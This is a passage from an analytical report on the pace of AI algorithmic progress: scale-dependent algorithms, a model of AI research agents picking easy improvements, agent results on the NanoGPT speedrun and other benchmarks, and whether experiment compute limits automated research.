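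A smooth curve like this can also look like a threshold. Suppose the two algorithms are equally good at 10^18 operations and the new algorithm's advantage grows with the cube root of compute. At 10^15 operations the new algorithm needs ten times as much compute as the old one, and at 10^21 it needs a tenth as much.

In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It was roughly sixfold at the highest loss compared and 26-fold at a lower one. Most later changes to the Transformer gave about the same benefit at every scale tested. The other large scale-dependent improvement was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The old and new rules gave similar results for small runs, but at the scale of 2025 frontier models the new one reduced the compute needed by nearly a factor of ten.

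The table shows the estimated gain over an LSTM from the innovations in the study. The figures vary somewhat between versions of the paper, and these come from the November 2025 version.

| Training compute | Estimated gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10^18 operations | 20-fold |
| 1.3 × 10^22 (frontier in 2023) | 6,930-fold |
| 2 × 10^23 (frontier in 2025) | 21,400-fold |

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as *A* multiplying by about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over ten years, these rates would multiply *A* by 58 and 9,500 respectively. The study's own frontier figure for 2012 to 2023 is slightly lower, at 2.23 times a year.

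The frontier rate reflects old discoveries as well as new ones, because it is estimated at a higher level of capability each year, and an old discovery such as the Transformer has a larger advantage at higher levels. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that recent models improve 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary modern Transformer, over which their advantage stays twofold from year to year.

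The frontier figures are also uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to runs with tens of thousands of times more compute. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

### If compute stops growing

If compute stopped growing, the advantage of existing scale-dependent algorithms would stop growing. The rate of algorithmic progress measured at the frontier would fall towards the rate at which researchers find improvements for runs of a fixed size. A new algorithm could still bring a large gain immediately, since today's largest runs would remain possible. But researchers couldn't use algorithms that work only in larger runs, and might never learn that they work.

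Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model. In the usual account, capability equals *A* times training compute *T*, so better algorithms can always make up for a lack of compute. In theirs,

C = min(A, T) · T

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing. Even a vast automated workforce would then make no further progress until it got more compute.

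They also give a good reason to doubt this. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because growing compute made those the algorithms they needed. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for ways to use small runs better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record can't show how many such methods exist, because few people with large budgets had a reason to look for them.

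Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore treats the finding as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to future progress. It adds that scale dependence can support an argument for or against a software-driven intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

### How long a new direction lasts

A new direction shows that the set of usable ideas has grown, but the returns to research, *r*, may not have risen, because researchers might quickly exhaust the new area too.

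Suppose that a new direction opens each time *A* × *T* rises tenfold, and that each direction raises *A* fivefold before it runs out. With fixed compute, the first direction brings *A* × *T* to only half the next threshold, and progress stops. If compute also doubles, the next direction opens. If each direction instead raised *A* tenfold, progress could continue without extra compute.

Even an endless chain of directions is compatible with low returns. Take the case where each direction raises *A* tenfold and opens the next. The outcome depends on how much research effort each one takes:

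| Effort needed for each new direction | Result |
|---|---|
| The same as for the last | Constant effort gives steady exponential growth |
| 10 times as much as for the last | *r* is 1 |
| 100 times as much as for the last | *r* is 0.5 |

The number of usable directions rises without limit in every row, so its growth is poor evidence about *r*. Whether capability itself can raise *r* is a separate question.

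Data on how fast gains shrink within a new direction would help. The clearest published figures from 2026 come from a METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. METR estimates that human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. This looks like rapid fishing out by the agents, but the curve comes from a single run on one task, and a stronger model might find improvements these agents missed.

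Some gains also seem to last longer. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models keep improving with longer reasoning, even when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training.

There is less evidence on reinforcement learning, because developers have published little about how its gains change with compute. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of pretraining data was probably a one-time boost, while data for later stages of training may be easier to keep producing. AI systems could also help design new reinforcement learning tasks, which would leave more room for progress. But there are hardly any public estimates of what developers spend on such data, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly the returns are falling.

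## AI agents and the easy improvements

METR found that agents soon ran short of NanoGPT improvements, as two of its researchers had predicted a few months earlier. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot in an apple orchard. The robot picks quickly and cheaply, but it reaches only the lower branches, so people have to pick the rest.

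Most models of AI research describe the state of a field with one number, such as *A*. The apple-picking model tracks both the share of ideas left within the agents' reach and the share left beyond it. Two algorithms can therefore be equally efficient but leave agents very different numbers of improvements to find, depending on who made the earlier ones.

### Low branches and high branches

Let *h* be the share of ideas that agents can reach. People can reach all of them. Each unit of money finds a constant proportion of the ideas still within the searcher's reach, at a rate of v_A for agents and v_H for people. After a laboratory has spent x_A on agents and x_H on people, the share of ideas still to be found is

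h · e^(−v_H·x_H − v_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−v_H·x_H)

The first term is the ideas that both can find, and the second is the ideas that only people can find.

Suppose *h* is 0.6, v_A is 5 and v_H is 1. At first, agents find ideas three times as fast as people for the same money, because they search 60% of the ideas at five times the rate. Their yield drops as the low branches empty. If *L* is the share left within reach and *U* the share left beyond it, the laboratory should switch to people when the yields are equal:

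v_A · L = v_H · (L + U)

With these numbers, 5L = L + 0.4, so the switch comes when *L* has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1. Half of all ideas then remain. The general formula for spending on agents up to this point is

x_A = (1/v_A) · ln[h(v_A − v_H) / ((1 − h)v_H)]

which gives about 0.36. People alone would have needed 0.69 to find the same number of ideas, so agents cut the cost almost in half. But spending another 0.36 on agents would find only a further 8% of the original ideas, compared with 50% the first time. Running an agent twice is much less useful than running it once and then paying a person.

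After the switch, people take the same fraction of the remaining ideas from high and low branches, so the share within the agents' reach stays at 20% and agents never become the better choice again. For the same reason, it doesn't matter how much people had found before the agents started, though the amount earlier agents had found matters a lot.

If the laboratory used only agents, it would never find more than 60% of the ideas, and one that used only people would overtake it at a budget of about 0.9. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly this pattern in RE-Bench, an earlier METR test with seven research-engineering tasks and 61 human experts.

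### One jump per model generation

Suppose the next generation of agents can reach 80% of the ideas. Three fifths of the half that remain are now within reach. The laboratory goes back to agents, spends another 0.36, and switches to people again when a quarter of the original ideas are left. So each generation produces one jump, followed by progress at the old human rate. Models in which AI multiplies the productivity of researchers, or replaces them one for one, predict a lasting acceleration instead.

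Cunningham and Shetty don't expect the jumps to be easy to see. Developers release models often and keep updating the software around them, people use AI in their own research, and human discoveries give agents new things to improve.

In the dynamic version of the model, agents work on AI itself, and the ideas found so far determine the reach of the next generation:

h_next = b · (a − a₀)

Here *a* is the number of ideas found, a₀ is the number needed to build the first useful agent, and *b* is the gain in reach from each further idea. If reach rises by a small amount, the agents find *f* new ideas for each point gained, where *f* is the density of ideas at that height. Those ideas raise reach again, by b·f times the previous rise. When b·f is 0.5, a rise of 10 points leads to further rises of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. When b·f is 1.5, the rises are 10, 15, 22.5 and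 so on, and agents keep improving their successors by larger amounts without human help.

Since *f* can vary with height, agents could accelerate where the tree has many ideas and stall where it has few. Nobody has estimated *b* or *f*, and Cunningham and Shetty call this version only a proof of concept.

### When discoveries open new ideas

Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that they assume no discovery creates room for others. The uncovering ratio *k* can add this effect. The illustration below uses invented numbers and isn't part of their model.

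Suppose each discovery makes *k* new ideas available, and a share *q* of these are within the agents' reach. If there were 1,000 ideas at the start, 500 are left when the laboratory switches to people, with 100 within the agents' reach and 400 beyond it. People then make 50 discoveries, 10 from the first group and 40 from the second. If *k* is zero, 90 and 360 ideas remain, and agents can still reach only 20% of them.

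With a *k* of 1 and a *q* of 60%, the same discoveries add 30 ideas within the agents' reach and 20 beyond it. This brings the totals to 120 within reach and 380 beyond it, so the agents' share rises to 24% and they are worth using again. If the agents' own discoveries open new ideas in the same way, the agents can make 50 discoveries before their share falls back to 20%.

The table shows how many discoveries agents make for each human one if the laboratory continues like this, with *q* at 60%.

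| k | If all discoveries open new ideas | If only human discoveries do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | No limit | 1 |

In the middle column, agents can continue without people once *k* reaches 2, but in the right-hand column they depend on people however high *k* is.

The value of *q* matters just as much. Human discoveries remove high and low ideas in proportion, so only new ideas can change the agents' share. That share rises above 20% only if *q* is above v_H/v_A, which is 20% here. If too many of the new ideas are hard, agents stay idle even when the number of ideas is growing. Cheaper agents lower this threshold, so if v_A were 10, a *q* above 10% would be enough.

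### Tuning a small model

The first well-known test came in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch. His agent edited the training code of a small GPT-2-like model, trained the model for about five minutes on one H100 processor, and kept edits that reduced the loss. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself and considered them real, but he didn't consider the work novel research. Most of the changes adjusted existing settings. Some only changed the random seed, so a few of the gains may have been luck.

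Four of the speedrun's first 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR (2026) rates all four as shallow or moderate, but they look much like a random sample of recent human records, so they don't show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. One system, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug contestants had missed for months.

METR's July 2026 experiment compared agents with people on cost by measuring each agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Six models each had one run of up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 H100s, starting from record 78. METR then repeated the timings to remove lucky results, and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them horizons of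 $3,300 and $2,300.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" but liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by profiling its own runs.

The horizons depend heavily on METR's rough estimate that a 1% speedup by humans costs $2,500. If the true cost is $1,000, both horizons fall below $200, and if it is $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. For that estimate, two contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six records with a combined speedup of 9.8%, and a language model estimated the effort behind every record from its code.

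By these estimates, a 1% speedup took people about the same amount of work throughout the drop in training time from 3 minutes to 1.5. That puts β near zero over one doubling of speed, so people experienced almost no fishing out. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the language model's estimates agreed only weakly with what the contestants recalled.

The starting point may also have limited the agents' gains. Record 78 already included improvements by earlier agents, so the apple-picking model would predict smaller gains from it. An older starting point can instead inflate the gains. When METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 applied later records that it remembered from its training data, and METR excluded those runs from its results.

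In *NanoGPT-Bench*, Intology, which builds AI research systems, compared agents with five months of human records. Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered 9.3% of the progress that people had made. The agents had about 2.7 days on one node of eight H100s, without internet access, and spent most of their compute on tuning settings. Claude Code and autoresearch considered changing the algorithm more often than Codex did, but tended not to implement such changes.

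### Larger runs and newer models

Prime Intellect, a company that develops models for autonomous research, ran its agents for longer. It used a newer track of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks in May and used about 14,000 processor-hours on 10,000 training runs. Opus reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. Both agents could read other contestants' public submissions and were good at combining and tuning what they found there. When the company accepted only new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

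Human contestants moved ahead at one point, and the agents then overtook them by building on the new human methods. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents needed new human records to keep improving. This resembles the right-hand column of the table above, in which human discoveries create work for agents but the agents' own discoveries don't. The agents also weren't running entirely on their own, since staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on them.

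In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models in 153 runs, without internet access and with eight H200 processors per run. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the latest record claimed by humans was 2,600 steps. The table shows the best run for each of six models.

| Model | Gap to the human record closed after one day | Gap closed in the end | Agent time (days) |
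|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 stopped making progress after the first day, and its successor got more than four times as far. This fits the prediction that progress jumps with each generation. Fable 5 fits less well, because half of its progress came after the first day.

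GPT-5.5 got down to about 2,950 steps in May, when it could read public submissions, but only to 3,234 in August, when it couldn't. The May run also had far more compute and some human supervision, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that other people's discoveries helped it a lot.

No run in August produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found similar ideas, but the stronger models were better at experiments. They repeated borderline tests and measured the random variation between runs, while weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one bad run or blamed an idea for a crash that their own code had caused. Reach, as Cunningham and Shetty call it, may therefore depend less on the depth of an idea than on the ability to notice a small gain in noisy results.

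The best runs also contradict the assumption that ideas are independent. Prime Intellect reports that when single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs that made training worse separately but better together. Opus 5 went back to a setting it had already tuned and set a record with a different value under its new recipe. Kimi K3 deleted two parts of an earlier record because a later discovery had made them useless. In these cases an agent's own discovery changed which ideas were worth trying next, so a *k* of zero can't be right even for agents working alone.

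These results come from few runs per model. Two runs of the same model typically ended their first day about 54 steps apart, and the company continued only the most promising runs. The order of neighbouring models in the table could easily change, but the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is about 500 steps.

### Research with and without a score

Agents working on the speedrun get a score after every attempt, which much research doesn't provide. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model for tables. Each agent had six days to write a paper, with $3,000 for model use and extra money for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the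 original papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, which most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not expected. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the second project, the agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and tried no others, although it had more than 100 hours left. Other AI systems that reviewed the drafts kept pointing out serious problems, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

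Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and failed in similar ways. This looks like a real limit on what these agents could achieve. But two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near.

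*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports much better results from agents. They had to train small models out of ten unwanted behaviours, such as deception or flattery, without making the models less capable. Five Opus 4.8 agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method they tried took about 30 minutes of training on one processor and was scored on three to five benchmarks. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

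The human baseline in this comparison was weak because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the highest scorer of about 150. A person with 150 attempts would probably have scored higher too.

A second part of the study is harder to explain with the apple-picking model. Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. If people can reach ideas that agents can't, the human ideas should have helped, but the two groups performed about the same, possibly because few people had tried to optimise these models on these benchmarks and many easy improvements were left. Agents mostly relied on known methods, and 98% of their proposals for reducing flattery were versions of a single published approach.

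Requiring novelty had a different effect here than in Prime Intellect's May experiment. On two of the behaviours, agents that had to propose unusual methods scored as well as the other agents or better, though one of the two new methods did worse in a separate behavioural test. Novel ideas may help more in areas where people have done less work.

The contrast between the two studies suggests that quick, reliable scores matter more than whether a task counts as research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why success on scored tasks may not carry over to alignment research in general. Much of that work is hard to check, so people and agents could miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong result.

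### A limit of the agent or of the problem

The table sets the main results against the model's assumptions.

| Assumption | Results that fit | Results that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Agents soon level off | METR: gains of 1–1.5% from runs of up to $10,000 | Prime Intellect: Fable 5 doubled its progress after the first day |
| Some research is beyond agents | Kirgis and colleagues: experts rejected both papers | Chen and colleagues: agents beat the best human ideas on seven behaviours |
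| Newer agents reach ideas that older ones can't | Prime Intellect: GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36% of the gap and GPT-5.5 only 8% | Prime Intellect: models had similar ideas but tested them with different skill |
| Discoveries don't open new ones | Chen and colleagues: human ideas gave agents no advantage | Prime Intellect: agents moved ahead again by building on new human methods |

An agent stops improving an algorithm either because few improvements are left or because it can't find the ones that remain. Its progress curve looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether anyone else can improve the algorithm from where the agent stopped.

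The agents in METR's experiment missed improvements that were still available. Record 78 took 85.56 seconds, and by June contestants had cut the time to 77.34 seconds, almost 10% less. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%, compared with the agents' 1–1.5%. The agents, or the software that ran them, were therefore the limit. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, but it doesn't think a cheaper one would have raised the final speedup much.

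GPT-5.5's failure to get below 3,234 steps in August was also due to a limit of the agent, since many other models went further. Fable 5 is harder to judge because it came within 126 steps of the human record. If a later agent passes that record and then stops, no human result will show whether more improvements exist. Prime Intellect similarly can't say whether the lack of new methods is due to the models or to a contest that leaves little room for novelty.

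Agents can improve quickly. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents based on models such as o3-mini struggled to reproduce known speedrun records even with an explanation of the exact code changes, but a year later agents were setting records.

The speedrun tests also predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) includes both models in a comparison of 16 coding agents at speeding up existing programs. The two agents with Anthropic's newest models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, each at least doubled the speed of 22 or more of the 32 programs. This shows that they are good at scored optimisation, but it is weak evidence of how well they would do open-ended research or improve algorithms that people have already spent years refining.

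A fairly simple experiment could estimate *q*. Researchers would run an agent on the speedrun until it stopped, add one new human discovery to the program, and run the same agent again. A control run without the discovery would show how much of the new progress came from extra time. Repeating this with several discoveries would show how often human work lets an agent find improvements it couldn't find before.

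## Experiment compute as the limit on testing ideas

Fifty training techniques can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If a single chip takes five minutes to test a combination, about as long as the tests in Karpathy's autoresearch, it can test all the pairs in about 4 days and all the triples in about 68. But testing whether a combination helps a much larger model might take 1,000 chip-hours, or 1.2 million chip-hours for all the pairs. At $2 per hour, which Epoch AI gives as the typical rental price of an H100, the pairs would cost about $2.5 million and the triples about $39 million.

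The size of the test also determines whether labour or compute is scarce. Suppose a researcher spends an hour writing the code for each combination and studying the result, or 1,225 hours for all the pairs. The five-minute tests need only 102 hours of chip time, so AI researchers who worked quickly would greatly speed up the project. With the larger tests, each combination needs 1,000 chip-hours and one hour of work, so even free labour would save very little. Compute is then the processing capacity that eventually limits growth in Weitzman's model.

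### How well labour can replace compute

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If *K* is experiment compute and *L* is labour, human or AI, research effort is

R = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ describes how important compute is, and the elasticity σ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ · L^(1−γ). Doubling both inputs always doubles R.

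Suppose labour grows while compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and *R* can never exceed γ^(σ/(σ−1)) · K. The table shows the factor by which *R* rises if the two inputs start equal and have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
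| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

Taken literally, both ends of the table are hard to believe. With σ at 2, a laboratory with no chips for experiments could still make progress by adding researchers, while any σ below 1 implies that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. But Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that, in principle, enough AI researchers could work through the arithmetic of a training run in their heads. The formula is a convenient approximation, and nobody has tested it over such large changes.

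Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends heavily on σ. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware and σ is above 1, acceleration requires an *r* above 1, as in Epoch's version of the Jones equation. At σ = 1 the requirement is stricter, because only part of research effort grows with *A*. Below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative. With a negative β, human researchers could accelerate growth without AI, which seems unlikely. A temporary speed-up is still possible when σ is below 1, and at σ = 0.83 it could be large.

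According to Forethought, estimates of σ for labour and physical capital in the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100 times the current pace. Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. The underlying studies typically compare situations where the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, and they count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. Firms also need time to reorganise around a newly abundant input, so estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1. Forethought thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because a ceiling below ten times the current pace seems implausible to it. That last argument is at best an informed guess, based on conversations with researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

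### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wants to do. If *w* is the wage, *p* the price of compute and *H* the number of employees, this implies

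ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory with a σ of 0.5 will use about three times as much compute per employee, and one with a σ of 2 will use a hundred times as much. The slope of the line through the data is the estimate of σ.

They estimated the equation in this form and got a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Then they replaced compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest models:

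E = x · K/T

Here *T* is training compute, and *x* describes how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, *x* is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

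The estimates differ because the price of a chip-hour fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. If wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper and the largest training run grows 1,000-fold, a frontier-sized experiment costs 100 times as much as before. Suppose the laboratory also spends a larger share of its budget on compute. Measured in chip-hours, compute became cheaper and the laboratory bought so much more of it that its spending on compute rose, which suggests that compute was replacing labour. Measured in experiments, the laboratory spent more on an input that had become more expensive, which suggests that it couldn't do without that input.

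Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and a different way of calculating the price of compute.

| Data | σ for compute | σ for frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute price | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of the threshold. With equal weights, though, that value implies a ceiling of about 325 times the current pace, which would hardly matter until AI labour was extremely abundant.

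Both estimates depend on weak data. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. More seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true number changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so its very close fit is not impressive.

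There is still some reason to prefer the second version. Adding training compute to the equation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first version were correct. But the change could also mean that both versions are wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The managers' estimates would need to be very precise because, with equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1. A tenfold increase in labour would distinguish these values of σ much better, and AI labour may eventually make such an experiment affordable.

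### Whether tests must grow with the frontier

Most of this disagreement comes from different views of what makes an experiment useful. Suppose a laboratory uses 10 million chip-hours for its largest training run and has another 10 million a year for experiments. If each useful test takes 1% of the compute in the largest run, the laboratory can run 100 tests a year. Now suppose its researchers raise *A* fourfold on the same hardware. If a test only has to reach the same capability as before, it takes a quarter of the compute, and the laboratory can run 400 a year. If a test still has to use 1% of the compute in the largest run, the number stays at 100.

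In the case with 400 tests, better algorithms let the laboratory run four times as many AI researchers and four times as many experiments on the same chips, assuming that training and running models become more efficient together. Research effort then rises fourfold whatever the value of σ, so the ceiling disappears. Research could accelerate even with σ near zero, as long as *r* was above 1. In the case with 100 tests, a σ near zero would leave research effort unchanged.

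Forethought argues that frontier-sized experiments can't have been a tight bottleneck on algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet progress did not slow. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown by a factor of 4–5 a year since 2010, and that the total stock of AI chips recently grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If both rates continued, the number of frontier-sized runs the world could do would fall by roughly a quarter every year, consistent with the decline Forethought describes.

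This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it has gaps. The leading laboratories may have gained a growing share of the world's chips, in which case their own experiments fell by less. They also hired very quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that larger runs increased the benefit of existing algorithms, which could have hidden a decline in new discoveries.

### How laboratories spend their compute

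Laboratories spend heavily on experiments, as one would expect if experiments limit progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about a tenth of this.

The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the rest of the year. Epoch also had to assume that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years in its accounts. The cost of the final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, the largest model, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures give about $130 million and the high ones about $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of the total, so the basic finding is fairly safe.

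Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put that share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public. The rest of the money pays for tests of new ideas, but also for synthetic training data and models that the companies never release. Because experiments involve failed jobs and waiting time, they use chips less fully than final runs do, so their share of the actual calculations is smaller than their share of the spending.

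These figures fit poorly with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is a third of training compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs, which is 27 times the ratio they assumed. This error would affect their estimates of σ only if the ratio had changed over the years, and there are no public figures to check whether it did.

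Total experiment compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute in 2026, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025. Calculations that hold compute fixed therefore describe a hypothetical case, which is useful for estimating what better software could do alone.

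Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that a laboratory should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of its best people, because every copy uses chips that could run experiments. This seems too strict, since an AI researcher that finds a bug before a 1,000-hour run can save far more compute than it uses.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress. They are also weak evidence about σ, because the share would have risen under any value of σ once agents became good enough to use.

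The long-run share depends on σ. If σ is below 1, a laboratory should use a smaller share of its compute for AI researchers and a larger share for experiments as the researchers need less compute to run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts a similar split for a leading company, with 5–10% of its compute running AI researchers, 35% going to experiments and 20% to synthetic data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of automated research, leaves the division of compute between these uses to later work.

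### Getting more from each chip-hour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 they imagined a company that replaced every employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, but they still thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. With equal weights in the substitution formula, 900 times the labour makes progress 2 times faster if σ is about 0.5 and 20 times faster if σ is about 0.93. The sample was very small and came from the interviewers' own network, and the researchers were guessing about a situation nobody has experienced. Their detailed comments on how to save compute are more useful than their overall estimates.

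Small-scale tests are already standard practice. The main constraint on running them is usually the time it takes to write the code, so AI labour could make them much more common. But they can't show whether a method works if it works only at scale. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works well for GPT-4.

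Researchers can partly deal with this by testing a technique at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend, but small errors in the trend grow with the distance extrapolated. Suppose loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is compute, and researchers estimate the exponent as −0.055 from small runs. Their predicted loss for a run 1,000 times larger is then 3.4% too low. Doubling the compute would reduce loss by the same amount, so the error could make a useless technique look as if it doubled *A*. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant ability to extrapolate does not change the conditions for acceleration. If AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, *x* would rise, which would have the same effect as a growing supply of compute.

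Early stopping saves compute on bad ideas. If researchers stop 90% of runs after a tenth of their length, the average test uses 19% of the compute of a full run, and the 1,225 large tests from the start of this section take about 233,000 chip-hours instead of 1.2 million. The saving cannot exceed tenfold unless they stop runs sooner. Early stopping also favours techniques that help immediately over those that take longer to help, such as the newer optimizers that take too long to warm up for the speedrun.

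The interviewees disagreed most about how much researchers could gain by choosing experiments better. One suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so a researcher with better judgement could gain a lot by running more of those. Another thought that people already choose well and that noise in the results limits what anyone can learn from past experiments. Prime Intellect's later tests give some support to both views, since the stronger agents got more out of their runs partly by repeating borderline tests, which uses more compute.

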